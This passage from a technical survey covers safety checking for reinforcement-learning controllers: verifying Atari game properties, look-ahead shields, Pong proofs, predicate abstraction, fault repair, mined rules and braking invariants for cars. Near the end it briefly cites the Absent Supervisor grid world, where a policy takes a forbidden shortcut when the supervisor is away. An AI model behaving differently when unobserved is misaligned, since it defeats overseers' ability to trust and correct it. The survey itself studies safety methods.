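The library has 43 hand-written properties for 31 games according to the paper's introduction, or 30 according to its description of the properties. The program recognises an unsafe state from the life counter, the score or the pixels on the screen. In Boxing, for example, the controller is knocked out when the opponent has landed 100 hits, so the program adds up the lost points until they reach 100.

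Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven trained controllers from five families of training algorithms, most of which they selected for their high scores. All date from before 2021, so the results do not show how newer controllers would perform.

The controller did nothing for a different number of steps at the start of each game, which gave 30 starting states. Because the game and the controller were otherwise deterministic, each start led to one run. The program followed every run to its end and recorded whether an unsafe state occurred. This multi-step check is exact for these 30 starts but does not cover others.

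Checking seven controllers against 43 properties gave 301 analyses. A controller satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe, which happened in 72 analyses, or 24 per cent.

| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| All seven controllers satisfied it | 4 |
| Some controllers satisfied it | 15 |
| Every controller violated it | 24 |

The four properties in the first row account for 28 of the 72 successes. Three of the four are minimal, which makes sense because a controller that violated them could hardly have scored any points in training. Overheating is in the last row.

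A single unsafe run in 30 counted as a violation, but most violations involved many more. In most analyses, the 30 runs were either all safe or all unsafe. Controllers with higher scores tended to have more safe runs (correlation 0.69), but fewer than half of each training algorithm's runs were safe.

The count of 24 depends heavily on the researchers' choice of properties, which they describe as highly subjective. Another Bowling property, for instance, counts every throw that is not a strike as a violation, so a controller can violate it without doing anything dangerous. The overheating result is more relevant to safety because the harm is real within the game and easy to avoid.

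### A shield that looks ahead

The researchers had no written model of the games, but they could run the emulator, the program that imitates the console, and return it to an earlier state. Their "bounded-prescience shield" uses this to try out actions before the controller takes them. The bound H is the number of steps it looks ahead. At each step of the real game, the shield works as follows:

1. It saves the current state and simulates the next H steps with the actions the policy would choose.
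2. If no unsafe state occurs, the controller takes the policy's first action in the real game.
3. If an unsafe state does occur, the shield returns to the saved state and tries other sequences of actions.
4. It selects the action that the policy scores highest among those that begin at least one safe sequence of H steps.
5. If no safe sequence exists, it lets the policy's original choice through.

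In the gun example, suppose the heat is 8 and the policy selects "fire". The first simulated step overheats the gun, so the shield backtracks, finds that waiting begins a safe sequence, and makes the controller wait. The designer only has to define when the gun counts as overheated, without writing the rule "heat ≥ 8 → not fire".

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield on two of the controllers, DQN and IQN, with a bound of 5. Both then satisfied all the shallow properties without further training. A bound of 3 was enough to fix the violations that the researchers considered simple. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that the controllers had already satisfied in most runs. But 26 of the 43 properties for DQN, and 21 for IQN, had no safe runs with or without the shield.

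The shielded controllers scored only slightly higher on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training had not removed the violations because avoiding them brought little extra reward.

A longer bound would help with delayed harm, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the bound. With n actions available at every step and a bound of H steps, there are up to nᴴ sequences to try. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million sequences for 5 steps and 3.6 trillion for 10. The shield usually tries far fewer, because the search stops if the policy's own sequence is safe, as it often is. In Bowling, however, the bound would have to be hundreds of frames. With a bound of 5, every throw looks safe when the player makes it, because the ball is still rolling when the simulation ends. By the time the miss is close enough for the shield to detect,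 no safe sequence is left.

The shield then lets the policy's choice through, and the controller still meets the paper's definition of "bounded safety", which requires it to choose an action that begins a safe sequence if one exists. If none exists, any action satisfies the definition. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, and it occurs just when the harm is about to happen. A designer can specify a better fallback, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest either taking a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the least risky action available.

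Even when a safe five-step sequence exists, it may lead to a state where every possible sixth step is unsafe. The shield searches again after every step, but by then there may be no safe sequence left. A bound of 5 therefore guarantees less than an invariant does.

### When the game does not obey

The shield's prediction is reliable only if the real game does what the simulation did. Researchers often add "sticky actions" to Atari games, so that at each step the emulator may repeat the previous action whatever the controller has chosen, often with a probability of 25 per cent. Suppose the example with the gun has this 25 per cent chance at each step. If the controller fires once at a heat of 0, the probability that the game repeats the shot four times in a row and overheats the gun is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. Only a policy that never fires is therefore certain never to overheat the gun.

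Könighofer and colleagues therefore describe shields that tolerate a small risk. The shield permits an action if the controller can then keep the probability of harm over a set number of steps below a threshold. In one of their experiments, a drone had to deliver a package between buildings while wind pushed it off course. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield or with a shield that permitted no risk, which forced it to fly all the way round a building.

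The threshold does not limit the total risk, however. In another of their examples, a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, and the aim is to keep the risk over four steps at 10 per cent or less. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the controller could act safely afterwards, and it permits the action at each later step for the same reason. A controller that takes the risk all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, chance of harm.

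### Working backwards from the failure

With a complete model of a game, a program can avoid the bound by working backwards from the failure. It first marks every unsafe state as dangerous. It then adds each state from which the environment can force the controller into a dangerous state, and repeats this until there are none left to add. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. A shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the controller out of the dangerous states.

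In Bowling, this calculation would mark the state just after a bad throw as dangerous, however long the ball takes to reach the pins, so the shield would forbid the throw. But somebody has to write the model, and a realistic one may have too many states to list.

### A Pong controller that never loses

Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama did write the model for a simplified version of Pong. Their proof in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* covers a game with a paddle at the bottom of the screen and a ball that bounces off the top and sides. The game has no opponent or friction, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position.

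The researchers trained a neural network, then used it to train a decision tree with only 31 nodes, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. The tree learned to imitate the network, with more weight on states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. Because each comparison and each equation of motion is linear within a region of the state space, a solver can handle the controller and the game together.

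The proof for Pong needs to cover only one bounce, even though a game can go on forever. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit up or down per step, so it takes at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. The researchers proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies to every later bounce.

A shield that tried every 40-step sequence of the three paddle actions would have to check 3⁴⁰ sequences, or about 12 billion billion, from a single state. The proof instead follows only the actions that the tree selects, and the solver handles whole regions of starting states at once.

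The first attempt failed because the solver found a counterexample for the tree, even though the tree and the network had both achieved the maximum score in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this flaw, although the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

They found two ways to fix it. One was to add a node at the top of the tree that selected a safer action in the problem region. The other was to make the paddle one unit longer, which changed the game but not the controller. After either change, the solver proved in just under five seconds that the controller never loses.

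For the real Atari version of Pong, Bastani and his co-authors had no equations of motion, so they could not prove anything about who wins. Instead, they checked how far the inputs could change before a larger, 769-node tree selected a different action. The check took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. It tests stability only at individual steps, so a controller could pass and still lose by consistently selecting the wrong action.

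### Grouping states with policy predicate abstraction

Many planning tasks have a written model but far too many states for a program to visit one by one. Policy predicate abstraction makes them manageable by sorting the states into groups. The method works as follows:

1. The program starts with some yes-or-no facts about the state, called predicates, such as "the heat is at least 10". States with the same answers form a group.
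2. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether there is a state in the first group where the policy selects an action that can lead to the second. If so, the program draws an arrow between them.
3. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting state's group to a group with unsafe states, the policy is safe.
4. If there is such a chain, the program checks whether a real run can follow it. If so, the policy is unsafe.
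5. If no real run can follow the chain, the program adds a predicate that splits a group and tries again.

The gun from Assault shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose the heat is a whole number that starts at 0 and rises by 2 with each shot. The policy fires at 0 to 6, waits at 7 and 8, and mistakenly fires at 9. The single predicate "the heat is at least 10" creates two groups, 0 to 9 and overheated. An arrow connects the first group to the second because the policy fires at 9. But no run that starts at 0 can follow this arrow, because the policy would have to fire at 7 to reach 9, and it waits at 7.

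The program can now add the predicate "the heat is at least 9". The groups become 0 to 8, 9 alone, and overheated. From the first group, firing leads to 8 at most and waiting lowers the heat, so no arrow leaves the group. This proves the gun never overheats. A step-wise check of "heat ≥ 8 → not fire" would still report the counterexample at 9, where the policy makes a real mistake, although no run reaches that heat.

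Ordinary predicate abstraction, an older technique, considers every action the game permits. It would also include a shot at 8, which overheats the gun and could be reached by a different policy. The newer method considers only the actions of the policy under test. This makes each question harder for the solver, because it has to analyze the neural network as well as the game.

### Policies that stall

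Early versions of the method let a policy select actions that were impossible in the current state, which ended the run. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) point out in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* that a policy could then count as safe simply because it stalled. They added a filter that restricts the policy to actions it can carry out. In the 8-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the method had proved one policy safe without the filter but found an unsafe run with it. They also changed the check so that a run ends when it reaches the goal, because a failure after that point does not matter.

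These changes made verification slower. For one policy that stacks six blocks, the time rose from 98 seconds to 22,756 seconds (more than six hours), even with several techniques to speed it up. For three policies that stack eight blocks, the check did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to policies that add up the outputs of several decision trees. These simpler policies were often orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural networks they had learned from, and usually performed about as well.

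Jain, Cascioli and colleagues also applied the method to the TurtleBot3. Researchers had previously checked whether the robot ever decides to drive forward when an obstacle is directly in front of it. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues checked whether it ever drives into an obstacle that is K steps away at the start. For a neural policy that had passed the single-step check, the proof took about the same time for every K they tried. Tree policies that had learned from an unsafe neural policy were safe because they turned away at the last step. The researchers consider this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it.

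Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tested networks whose hidden units are logical formulas built from "and" and "or". Within 24 hours, the method produced a verdict on 5 of 26 ordinary neural policies. It produced a verdict on 12 of the new networks when they had learned to copy the neural policies' choices, and on 16 when they had learned to copy the policies' scores for all the actions.

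Most of these verdicts were "unsafe". The networks that copied scores produced four proofs of safety, but they reached their goals much less often on several tasks. Putrich and colleagues note that even a policy proved safe may loop forever without reaching its goal. The filter cannot prevent this, because every action in the loop is possible.

### Tracing a failure to one decision

Most of the decisions in an unsafe run may have been fine, so an engineer repairing the policy needs to know which decision to change. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that stops at 17 red lights before it drives too fast.

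An earlier paper, *Debugging a Policy*, had argued that a policy is to blame for a failure only if another policy could have done better. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) applied fault analysis to safety in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. A decision is a fault if it meets three conditions:

- It occurs in a run of the policy.
- Before the decision, some policy could still have guaranteed safety.
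- After the decision, at least one possible outcome is a state from which no policy can guarantee safety.

The state after a fault is dangerous in the sense used for shields, although nothing bad may have happened yet, as when a car is going too fast to brake in time but has not crashed. In Bowling, the fault is the throw, and no decision in the hundreds of frames that follow is worth changing. In Assault, the fault is the shot that overheats the gun. Whether a rule about the last action can help therefore depends on the time between the fault and the failure.

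A run may contain several faults. If the outcome of an action depends partly on chance, a controller may get into a dangerous state, escape by luck and make the same mistake again.

To find a fault, a program has to decide whether a state is still safe, and this requires considering every policy, not just the one under test. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, show that the most effective existing algorithm for this takes exponential time in the worst case. Their new algorithm is as fast in favourable cases and avoids the exponential growth.

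Cascioli and colleagues use faults to repair policies made of decision trees. Their program searches for unsafe runs, finds the faults in them, and changes the numbers in the trees as little as possible so that the policy decides differently in those states. It repeats this until it finds no new faults, and then tries to prove the policy safe. Five of the tasks show how the results varied:

| Task | Starts with a possible failure, before and after | Runs that reach the goal, before and after | Proved safe |
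|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft parts on storage racks (smallest version) | 100% → 0% | 85.0% → 100% | yes |
| Truck on a long one-way line | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | no |
| Truck on an icy two-way line | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | yes |
| Eight blocks, move costs unknown to the policy | 1.1% → 0% | 92.0% → 77.7% | yes |
| Eight blocks, move costs known to the policy | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | no |

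The repair often helped the policy do its task, since a run that ends in failure cannot reach the goal. With the blocks, however, the repaired policies began to loop. Cascioli and colleagues call this the only exception to their finding that making policies safe did not worsen their performance, but the truck on the icy two-way line also reached its goal less often. They proved safety for six tasks, three of them with policy predicate abstraction.

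For comparison, the researchers also tried forbidding each faulty decision only in the exact state where it had occurred. For the truck on the long one-way line, the program had collected 11,349 faults, but after all of them were forbidden, failure was still possible from 95.3 per cent of the starts. Changing the numbers in the trees reduced this to 1.2 per cent because it also affected decisions in similar states.

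Neither kind of repair can make a controller safe when no safe policy exists. On an icy one-way line, the truck may slide past its packages whatever it does, and after the repair, failure was still possible from every starting state. Cascioli and colleagues argue that faults are still worth fixing, just as a driver should stop at red lights even on an icy road where nobody can guarantee safety.

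## Freeway and Pac-Man: written rules and learned rules

Engineers wrote most of the rules in the earlier cases by hand, before any check. A person can instead watch the controller and step in. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person oversaw a controller in Atari games for four hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions. The method prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple, but the researchers calculated that harder tasks would need an infeasible amount of human labour. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) replaced the person with written rules.

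### Overriding a choice with a written rule

In the Atari game Freeway, the player has to cross a busy road as often as possible before time runs out. The actions are moving up, moving down and staying in place. One of the rules is

(a car is close ∧ the car is directly above) → not up

The state condition describes relations between objects rather than their coordinates, so this one rule covers every car anywhere on the road. The program reads the objects' positions from the console's memory and considers only the objects near the player.

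Nikonova and colleagues define a rule as a combination of relations and an action that would compromise safety, but their printed rule has "not up" where they mean "up". The algorithm still works because it also negates the chosen action before comparing the two. An engineer who copied the printed rule into a solver would be checking the opposite of what was intended.

During training, controllers of this kind take a random action with some small probability in order to explore, and otherwise take the action with the highest score. Nikonova and colleagues built two versions of the override:

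- Guided Exploration picks the random actions only from those the rules permit. It does not check the highest-scoring action.
- Full Guidance also checks the highest-scoring action and, if a rule forbids it, replaces it with a random permitted one.

With Guided Exploration, the controller can still move the player into a car if it follows its scores in an unfamiliar state. Full Guidance prevents this, but it chooses the replacement action without using the scores. If a car is directly above and no other rule applies, the player is as likely to move down and lose ground as to wait. The look-ahead shield for Atari games instead takes the permitted action that the policy scores highest.

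The table shows the highest reward each controller reached in 25,000 training episodes, next to a human reference score:

| Game | No rules | Guided Exploration | Full Guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 | 6,952 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 | 1,669 |

These are peaks, so they don't show how well the controllers usually played. The controllers with rules also died or collided less often during training in all five games tested, though the reduction was smaller in some, such as Ms. Pac-Man. Nikonova and colleagues deliberately chose games in which a player has to stay safe to score well, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where safety and success conflict, as they did for the siege tank.

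The rules for Space Invaders require the ship to move when a bullet is close. They do not require it to be aligned before it fires, so a controller could obey them all and shoot at random. They may still restrict firing indirectly. The plain "fire" action leaves the ship where it is, so a rule that makes the ship dodge has to forbid "fire" as well as "do nothing".

### When the rules forbid every action

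Suppose that in Freeway one car is close above the player, another is close below, and a third is about to hit the player from the side. The rules then forbid moving up, moving down and staying. The algorithm in *Don't do it* picks one of these three actions at random, even if another would do less harm. Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge that such situations occur: their rules look only one step ahead, so the player may end up with no way to avoid a car.

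A designer can rank the violations instead. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a "vegan" Pac-Man who must not eat any ghost and a "vegetarian" one who must not eat the blue ghost. Pac-Man takes an action that complies with the rules if there is one, and otherwise the "least evil" action. If every move meant eating a ghost, a designer who considered the blue ghost more important could make Pac-Man eat another one. The designer also has to write this ranking, and could get it wrong.

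Neither fallback helps if the mistake came earlier, as with the bad throw in Bowling. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes the same problem for controllers restricted to legal actions. Rules can cover more steps ahead, as the two-step rules for Pac-Man in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) do, but they also need assumptions about how the ghosts move.

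### Dangers that no rule covers

A controller can also obey every rule and crash because nobody wrote a rule for the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each car in Freeway fills one cell and moves one cell to the right at the same moment as the player moves. The rule forbids moving up only if a car is directly above:

| Position of the car in the next lane | Does the rule permit "up"? | Result of moving up |
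|---|---|---|
| directly above the player | no | no collision, because the car moves on |
| one cell further left | yes | collision |

The rule forbids the harmless move and permits the harmful one, much as the alignment rule does with a moving target. Both rules need a state condition that includes speed and direction. In *Don't do it*, "above" refers to a cone rather than a single column, so the actual rules may cover some of these cars.

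The rules for vegan Pac-Man have a similar gap. If he is only forbidden to move into a ghost, he can still eat one that moves into him. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* therefore adds a rule against stopping where a ghost could reach him, but notes that he may still eat one.

As with the siege tank, a solver that searches for violations cannot find such gaps, but an engineer can find them by examining accidents. For each collision, the engineer can check whether a rule forbade the last action. If none did, a rule is missing or too narrow. If the rules forbade every action, the mistake probably came earlier. The method that collects rules from a robot's collisions automates part of this work.

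Nikonova and colleagues also tried a learned rule in Crossroad, a simple road-crossing game with seven cars. They trained a classifier to label states safe or unsafe and used it to reject actions that led to an unsafe state. The controller learned almost as quickly as with the hand-written rules. But the classifier is applied to the state that follows an action, so the program has to predict that state first, which the hand-written rules do not require.

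### Mining rules from a trained policy

Engineers can also extract rules from the decisions of a trained policy. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) did this for Pac-Man and simulated driving in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026) presented the method in their talk *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, with simple examples of its two kinds of rule. A positive rule describes an action the policy takes, such as "food to the south → south", and a negative rule describes one it avoids, such as "ghost near to the north → not north".

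The mining works as follows:

1. The program runs the policy for 600 episodes and records each state and action.
2. It estimates which features of the state matter most to the policy's decisions.
3. A rule-learning algorithm searches for conditions that predict when the policy takes an action or gives it the lowest score.
4. The program discards rules that are correct in less than 90 per cent of cases or that apply in less than 1 per cent of them.

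The result describes what the policy usually does. A rule about ghosts can pass the filter even if it is wrong one time in ten, and in some of those cases the policy may move Pac-Man towards the ghost.

The program then generalises the rules using symmetries known to an engineer. A policy that avoids walking into a wall to the north should also avoid walls in the other directions, so the program rotates the rule by 90 degrees three times and gets four rules from one. In the driving tasks, it swaps left and right or applies a rule about one neighbouring car to the others.

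Software testers call such a symmetry a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026) defines it as an implication in which a certain relation between two inputs requires a matching relation between their outputs. A tester can use it without knowing the correct output for either input. For example, a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat, even if nobody can define a cat exactly. Passing such a test is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a policy that walks into walls in all four directions would also pass.

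Finally, the program enforces the generalised rules while the policy plays. If the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the controller takes it. Otherwise, the program blocks the actions that the negative rules forbid, and the controller takes the highest-scoring action that remains. If none remains, it chooses an action at random, as in *Don't do it*.

Applying positive rules before prohibitions is risky for safety. Suppose food and a nearby ghost are both to the south. The positive rule "food to the south → south" takes priority over "ghost near to the south → not south", so Pac-Man walks towards the ghost. This conflict can arise when the researchers combine several mined rules, but not when they test one at a time, because the rotated versions of a single rule are either all positive or all negative. An engineer using the rules for safety would apply the prohibitions first.

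### Reading an improvement as a weakness

Tappler and colleagues trained five policies for each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. For each mined rule, they enforced all the generalised versions for 250 games of Pac-Man or 100 driving episodes. If the average reward rose significantly, they concluded that the policy had a weakness, in that it had learned the rule for some situations but not for related ones.

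In Pac-Man, 8 to 16 per cent of the mined rules revealed a weakness, depending on the level, compared with 0 to 4 per cent of randomly generated rule sets. In the driving tasks, the figures were 5 to 16 per cent for mined rules and 0 to 24 per cent for random ones, and the random rules did better in three of the five tasks. The paper's text gives 5 to 24 per cent for mined rules, but its tables show 24 per cent only for random rules. The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.05, so up to one in twenty rules that made no difference could have passed by chance. The 5 per cent in the basic highway task is therefore weak evidence.

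One useful rule in Pac-Man was "no food to the north and a wall to the north → not north". For some other directions, the policies had learned only narrower versions with extra conditions, so enforcing the simple rule in all four directions raised the reward. Walking into a wall wastes a step and loses one point, so this weakness makes the policy inefficient but not dangerous.

The researchers then combined rules, keeping each addition only if it raised the reward further. They compared the result with the original policy and with policies trained for twice as long:

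| Task | Original policy | Twice the training | Original policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules helped more than doubling the training in all eleven tasks, although the gain at the intersection was small.

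A higher reward does not necessarily mean safer behaviour. In Pac-Man, colliding with a dangerous ghost loses 500 points, and eating a vulnerable ghost earns 200. The gain of 423 points in the original level could come from fewer collisions or from eating about two more ghosts per game. The method also misses weaknesses that do not lower the reward. In the Absent Supervisor grid world, for example, enforcing "never enter the punishment tile" would lower the reward whenever the supervisor was away, so the method would not detect the policy's short cut as a weakness.

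Mined rules can also help explain why a policy fails. An appendix to *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* compares policies from two training algorithms, DQN and PPO. The PPO policies chased ghosts so aggressively that they often ran into ones that were not vulnerable. In the small level, 82 per cent of the rules mined from DQN policies and 78 per cent of those from PPO policies mentioned ghosts, but only 21 per cent of the PPO rules mentioned whether a ghost was vulnerable, compared with 60 per cent of the DQN rules. The PPO policies seem to have learned to chase ghosts without checking the condition that makes it safe. This finding did not lead to a fix, because enforcing mined rules works poorly with PPO.

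### When a rule and the policy disagree

McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, measured how often a policy follows the rules that summarise it. Their controller had to reach a goal in a grid of 25 cells without stepping into lava. It could move forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers recorded the decisions of three trained policies over 1,500 episodes, and a program searched for short rules that predicted the action from the contents of nearby cells. The second pair of rules in the table applies only when the controller turns:

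| Rule | Agreement with the policy |
|---|---|
| lava ahead → turn | 99% |
| wall ahead → turn | 58% |
| goal to the right → turn right | 100% |
| wall to the left → turn right | 88% |

Even with 99 per cent agreement, a single error can end an episode, because a controller that faces lava and does not turn steps into it. If the controller faced lava three times per episode with a 1 per cent chance of error each time, about 3 per cent of episodes (1 − 0.99³) would end that way. In the experiment, the controllers failed in 3 per cent of episodes overall, sometimes because they got stuck and ran out of steps.

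The wall rule describes the policy poorly, since the policy moved forward against the wall in 42 per cent of cases. A stuck controller may repeat the same decision many times, so this figure may come from only a few situations.

McCarthy and colleagues suggest feeding such rules back to the controller as constraints. How often the policy already follows a rule is a bad guide to whether to enforce it. The policy often breaks "wall ahead → turn", so enforcing that rule would correct wasteful moves. The policy follows "wall to the left → turn right" more often, but enforcing it in every state would do harm because the controller could never walk along a wall on its left. The lava rule is a good candidate. It would prevent the rare fatal steps, and the controller can always obey it because turning does not move it to another cell.

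### Explaining a shield with decision trees

A program can also compute rules from a model of the environment, as shields do, but the result is usually a huge table of permitted actions that nobody can read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into small decision trees. They first calculate the risk of each action, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards, and sort the states into four groups:

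- In a safe state, the risk of every action is within a set limit.
- In a critical state, some actions exceed the limit.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the limit, but no violation has occurred yet.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already occurred.

One tree explains which group a state belongs to, a second explains which actions the shield permits there, and a third shows what could follow a forbidden action. In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that the shield permits only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

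Each path through the second tree can be read as an action rule, such as "critical and distance below 5 metres → brake". In the largest driving task, the shield's table has 232,216 entries and a single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. The first tree has 57 nodes, and the second-level trees average 45. Rieder and colleagues require the first tree to classify every state correctly, so it always matches the shield's analysis, unlike the lava rules, which did not always match the policy. They judged how easy the trees are to understand by their size and have not yet tested them on people. The trees stay small only if an engineer supplies suitable conditions, such as the distance to the nearest car.

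In a dangerous state, the shield permits only the action with the lowest risk, which avoids the random choice in *Don't do it*. Rieder and colleagues tested this on a frozen lake with holes, where the controller has a 5 per cent chance of slipping in another direction on each move. The controller learned to reach the goal with the shield, but without it learned to stay near the start, where it was safe.

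In the largest driving task, the shield's model of the environment was slightly inaccurate, and the shielded controller crashed a few times during training. A tree that reproduces the shield exactly also reproduces its errors, so its rule for permitting an action can be clear even when that action leads to a crash.

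## A car: accelerate only if it can still stop

For a slow robot, one fixed distance can define "obstacle ahead". A car needs more room to stop the faster it goes, and it keeps moving after its controller decides to brake. A rule for accelerating must therefore account for speed, brakes and reaction time. If the state condition includes these correctly, a car that obeys the rule at every decision never hits the obstacle.

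### How much room the car needs

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. It accelerates at A and brakes at B, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds. Braking to a stop takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2B).

If the controller selects "accelerate", it may have to wait T seconds before it can change its mind. By then, the car has travelled vT + AT²/2 and its speed is v + AT. It needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. The gap must cover both distances:

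gap ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

gap ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

The first term is the distance the car needs to stop from its current speed. The second contains the distance it travels before the next decision, AT²/2 + vT. The factor A/B adds the extra distance needed to stop from the higher speed.

For v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the stopping distance is 10 m. The car travels 0.25 + 5 = 5.25 m before the next decision, and 1.4 × 5.25 = 7.35. Accelerating therefore requires a gap of 17.35 m. Setting A to zero gives the condition for keeping the same speed:

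| Action at 10 m/s | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Brake | 10 m |
| Keep the same speed | 15 m |
| Accelerate | 17.35 m |

A rule that covered only acceleration would let the car drive into the obstacle at a constant speed. Every action except braking therefore needs its own precondition. Below 15 m, these preconditions allow only braking, so together they amount to an obligation, like the traffic rules for ships in the next section.

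### A tempting rule that fails

A simpler rule is "accelerate only if the gap exceeds the current stopping distance". At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop, so the rule lets it accelerate when the gap is 12 m. Half a second later, the car is moving at 11 m/s and needs 12.1 m to stop, but only 6.75 m remain. Even if it brakes from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h). The car followed the rule, because the gap exceeded the stopping distance when it began to accelerate.

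At 12 m from the obstacle, the correct conditions permit only braking. After half a second of braking, the car has 7.625 m left and needs 5.625 m to stop, so it comes to rest with 2 m to spare.

### Why the rule works for ever

The proof uses the invariant "the car can still stop", or gap ≥ v²/(2B). The margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, so the invariant holds as long as the margin is not negative. Each permitted action preserves it:

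- Braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the margin stays the same. In the example above, it is 2 m before and after the half-second of braking.
- Accelerating for t seconds reduces the margin by (A/B + 1)(At²/2 + vt). The rule permits it only if the margin can cover this loss for the full T seconds. If the controller decides again sooner, the loss is smaller.
- Keeping the same speed for t seconds reduces the margin by vt, and its precondition covers this loss in the same way.

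Therefore, if the margin is zero or more at one decision, it is also zero or more at the next and, by the same argument, at every later one. The gap can't become negative because it is never smaller than the stopping distance. It can reach zero, so an engineer who wants the car to stop before touching the obstacle should replace "≥" with ">".

The proof requires the invariant to hold at the start. It also requires braking to be available at every decision, because braking is the only safe action for a moving car when the margin is zero. A rule that checks the invariant only before the car accelerates fails because the invariant may not hold afterward.

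The braking condition looks only one decision ahead, but it ensures that the car can still brake safely after that decision. This prevents dead ends, which the look-ahead shield for Atari games can allow.

### Learning within the permitted actions

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used such conditions to restrict a controller while it learned. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, starts with a proof that certain actions are safe in a model of the environment. At each step, it then does the following:

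1. It checks whether the last change in the environment fits the model.
2. If so, the learner chooses among the actions that the proof permits.
3. If not, the learner may choose any action.
4. The learner observes the result and updates its policy.

Fulton and Platzer proved that, if the model is accurate, the controller never enters an unsafe state, even during training. They tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another and adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance. The condition is the same as above, with v as the speed at which the cars approach each other. But the printed model uses A for the acceleration that opens the gap and B for the one that closes it, so a reader has to swap the two letters.

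The learner used Q-learning, which in this version keeps a table of the expected total reward for each action in each state. After training, the researchers ran the policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable, 12,848 in total:

| Training | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,000 steps | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Restricted, 1,000 steps | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
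| Ordinary, 100,000 steps | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted, 100,000 steps | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The restriction prevented every crash, but after 100,000 steps the car still fell behind the leader from 96 per cent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the restricted learner fell behind less often than the ordinary one, but their table contradicts this. The restricted learner did more often follow the leader steadily, and they conclude that the restriction makes learning more efficient. However, the ordinary learner was a weak baseline, because it crashed from more than 80 per cent of the starting states.

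In another experiment, the simulator had a 5 per cent chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together, a jump that the model did not include. The number of starting states that led to a crash was 3 to 7 for the restricted policies, depending on the length of training, and more than 10,500 for the ordinary ones. Fulton and Platzer attribute the few remaining crashes to the jumps. In the example with the stationary obstacle, a car could survive a sudden loss of 2 m only if it had a margin of at least 2 m.

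The method drops its restrictions when the model fails because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. This can make matters worse. If the road is slippery, for example, braking is probably still the best action, but the learner may now accelerate. Fulton and Platzer also tested a variant that rewards the learner for returning to situations that fit the model. It reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34 at the highest level of disturbance, but only from 3 to 2 at the lowest.

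### Computing the conditions automatically

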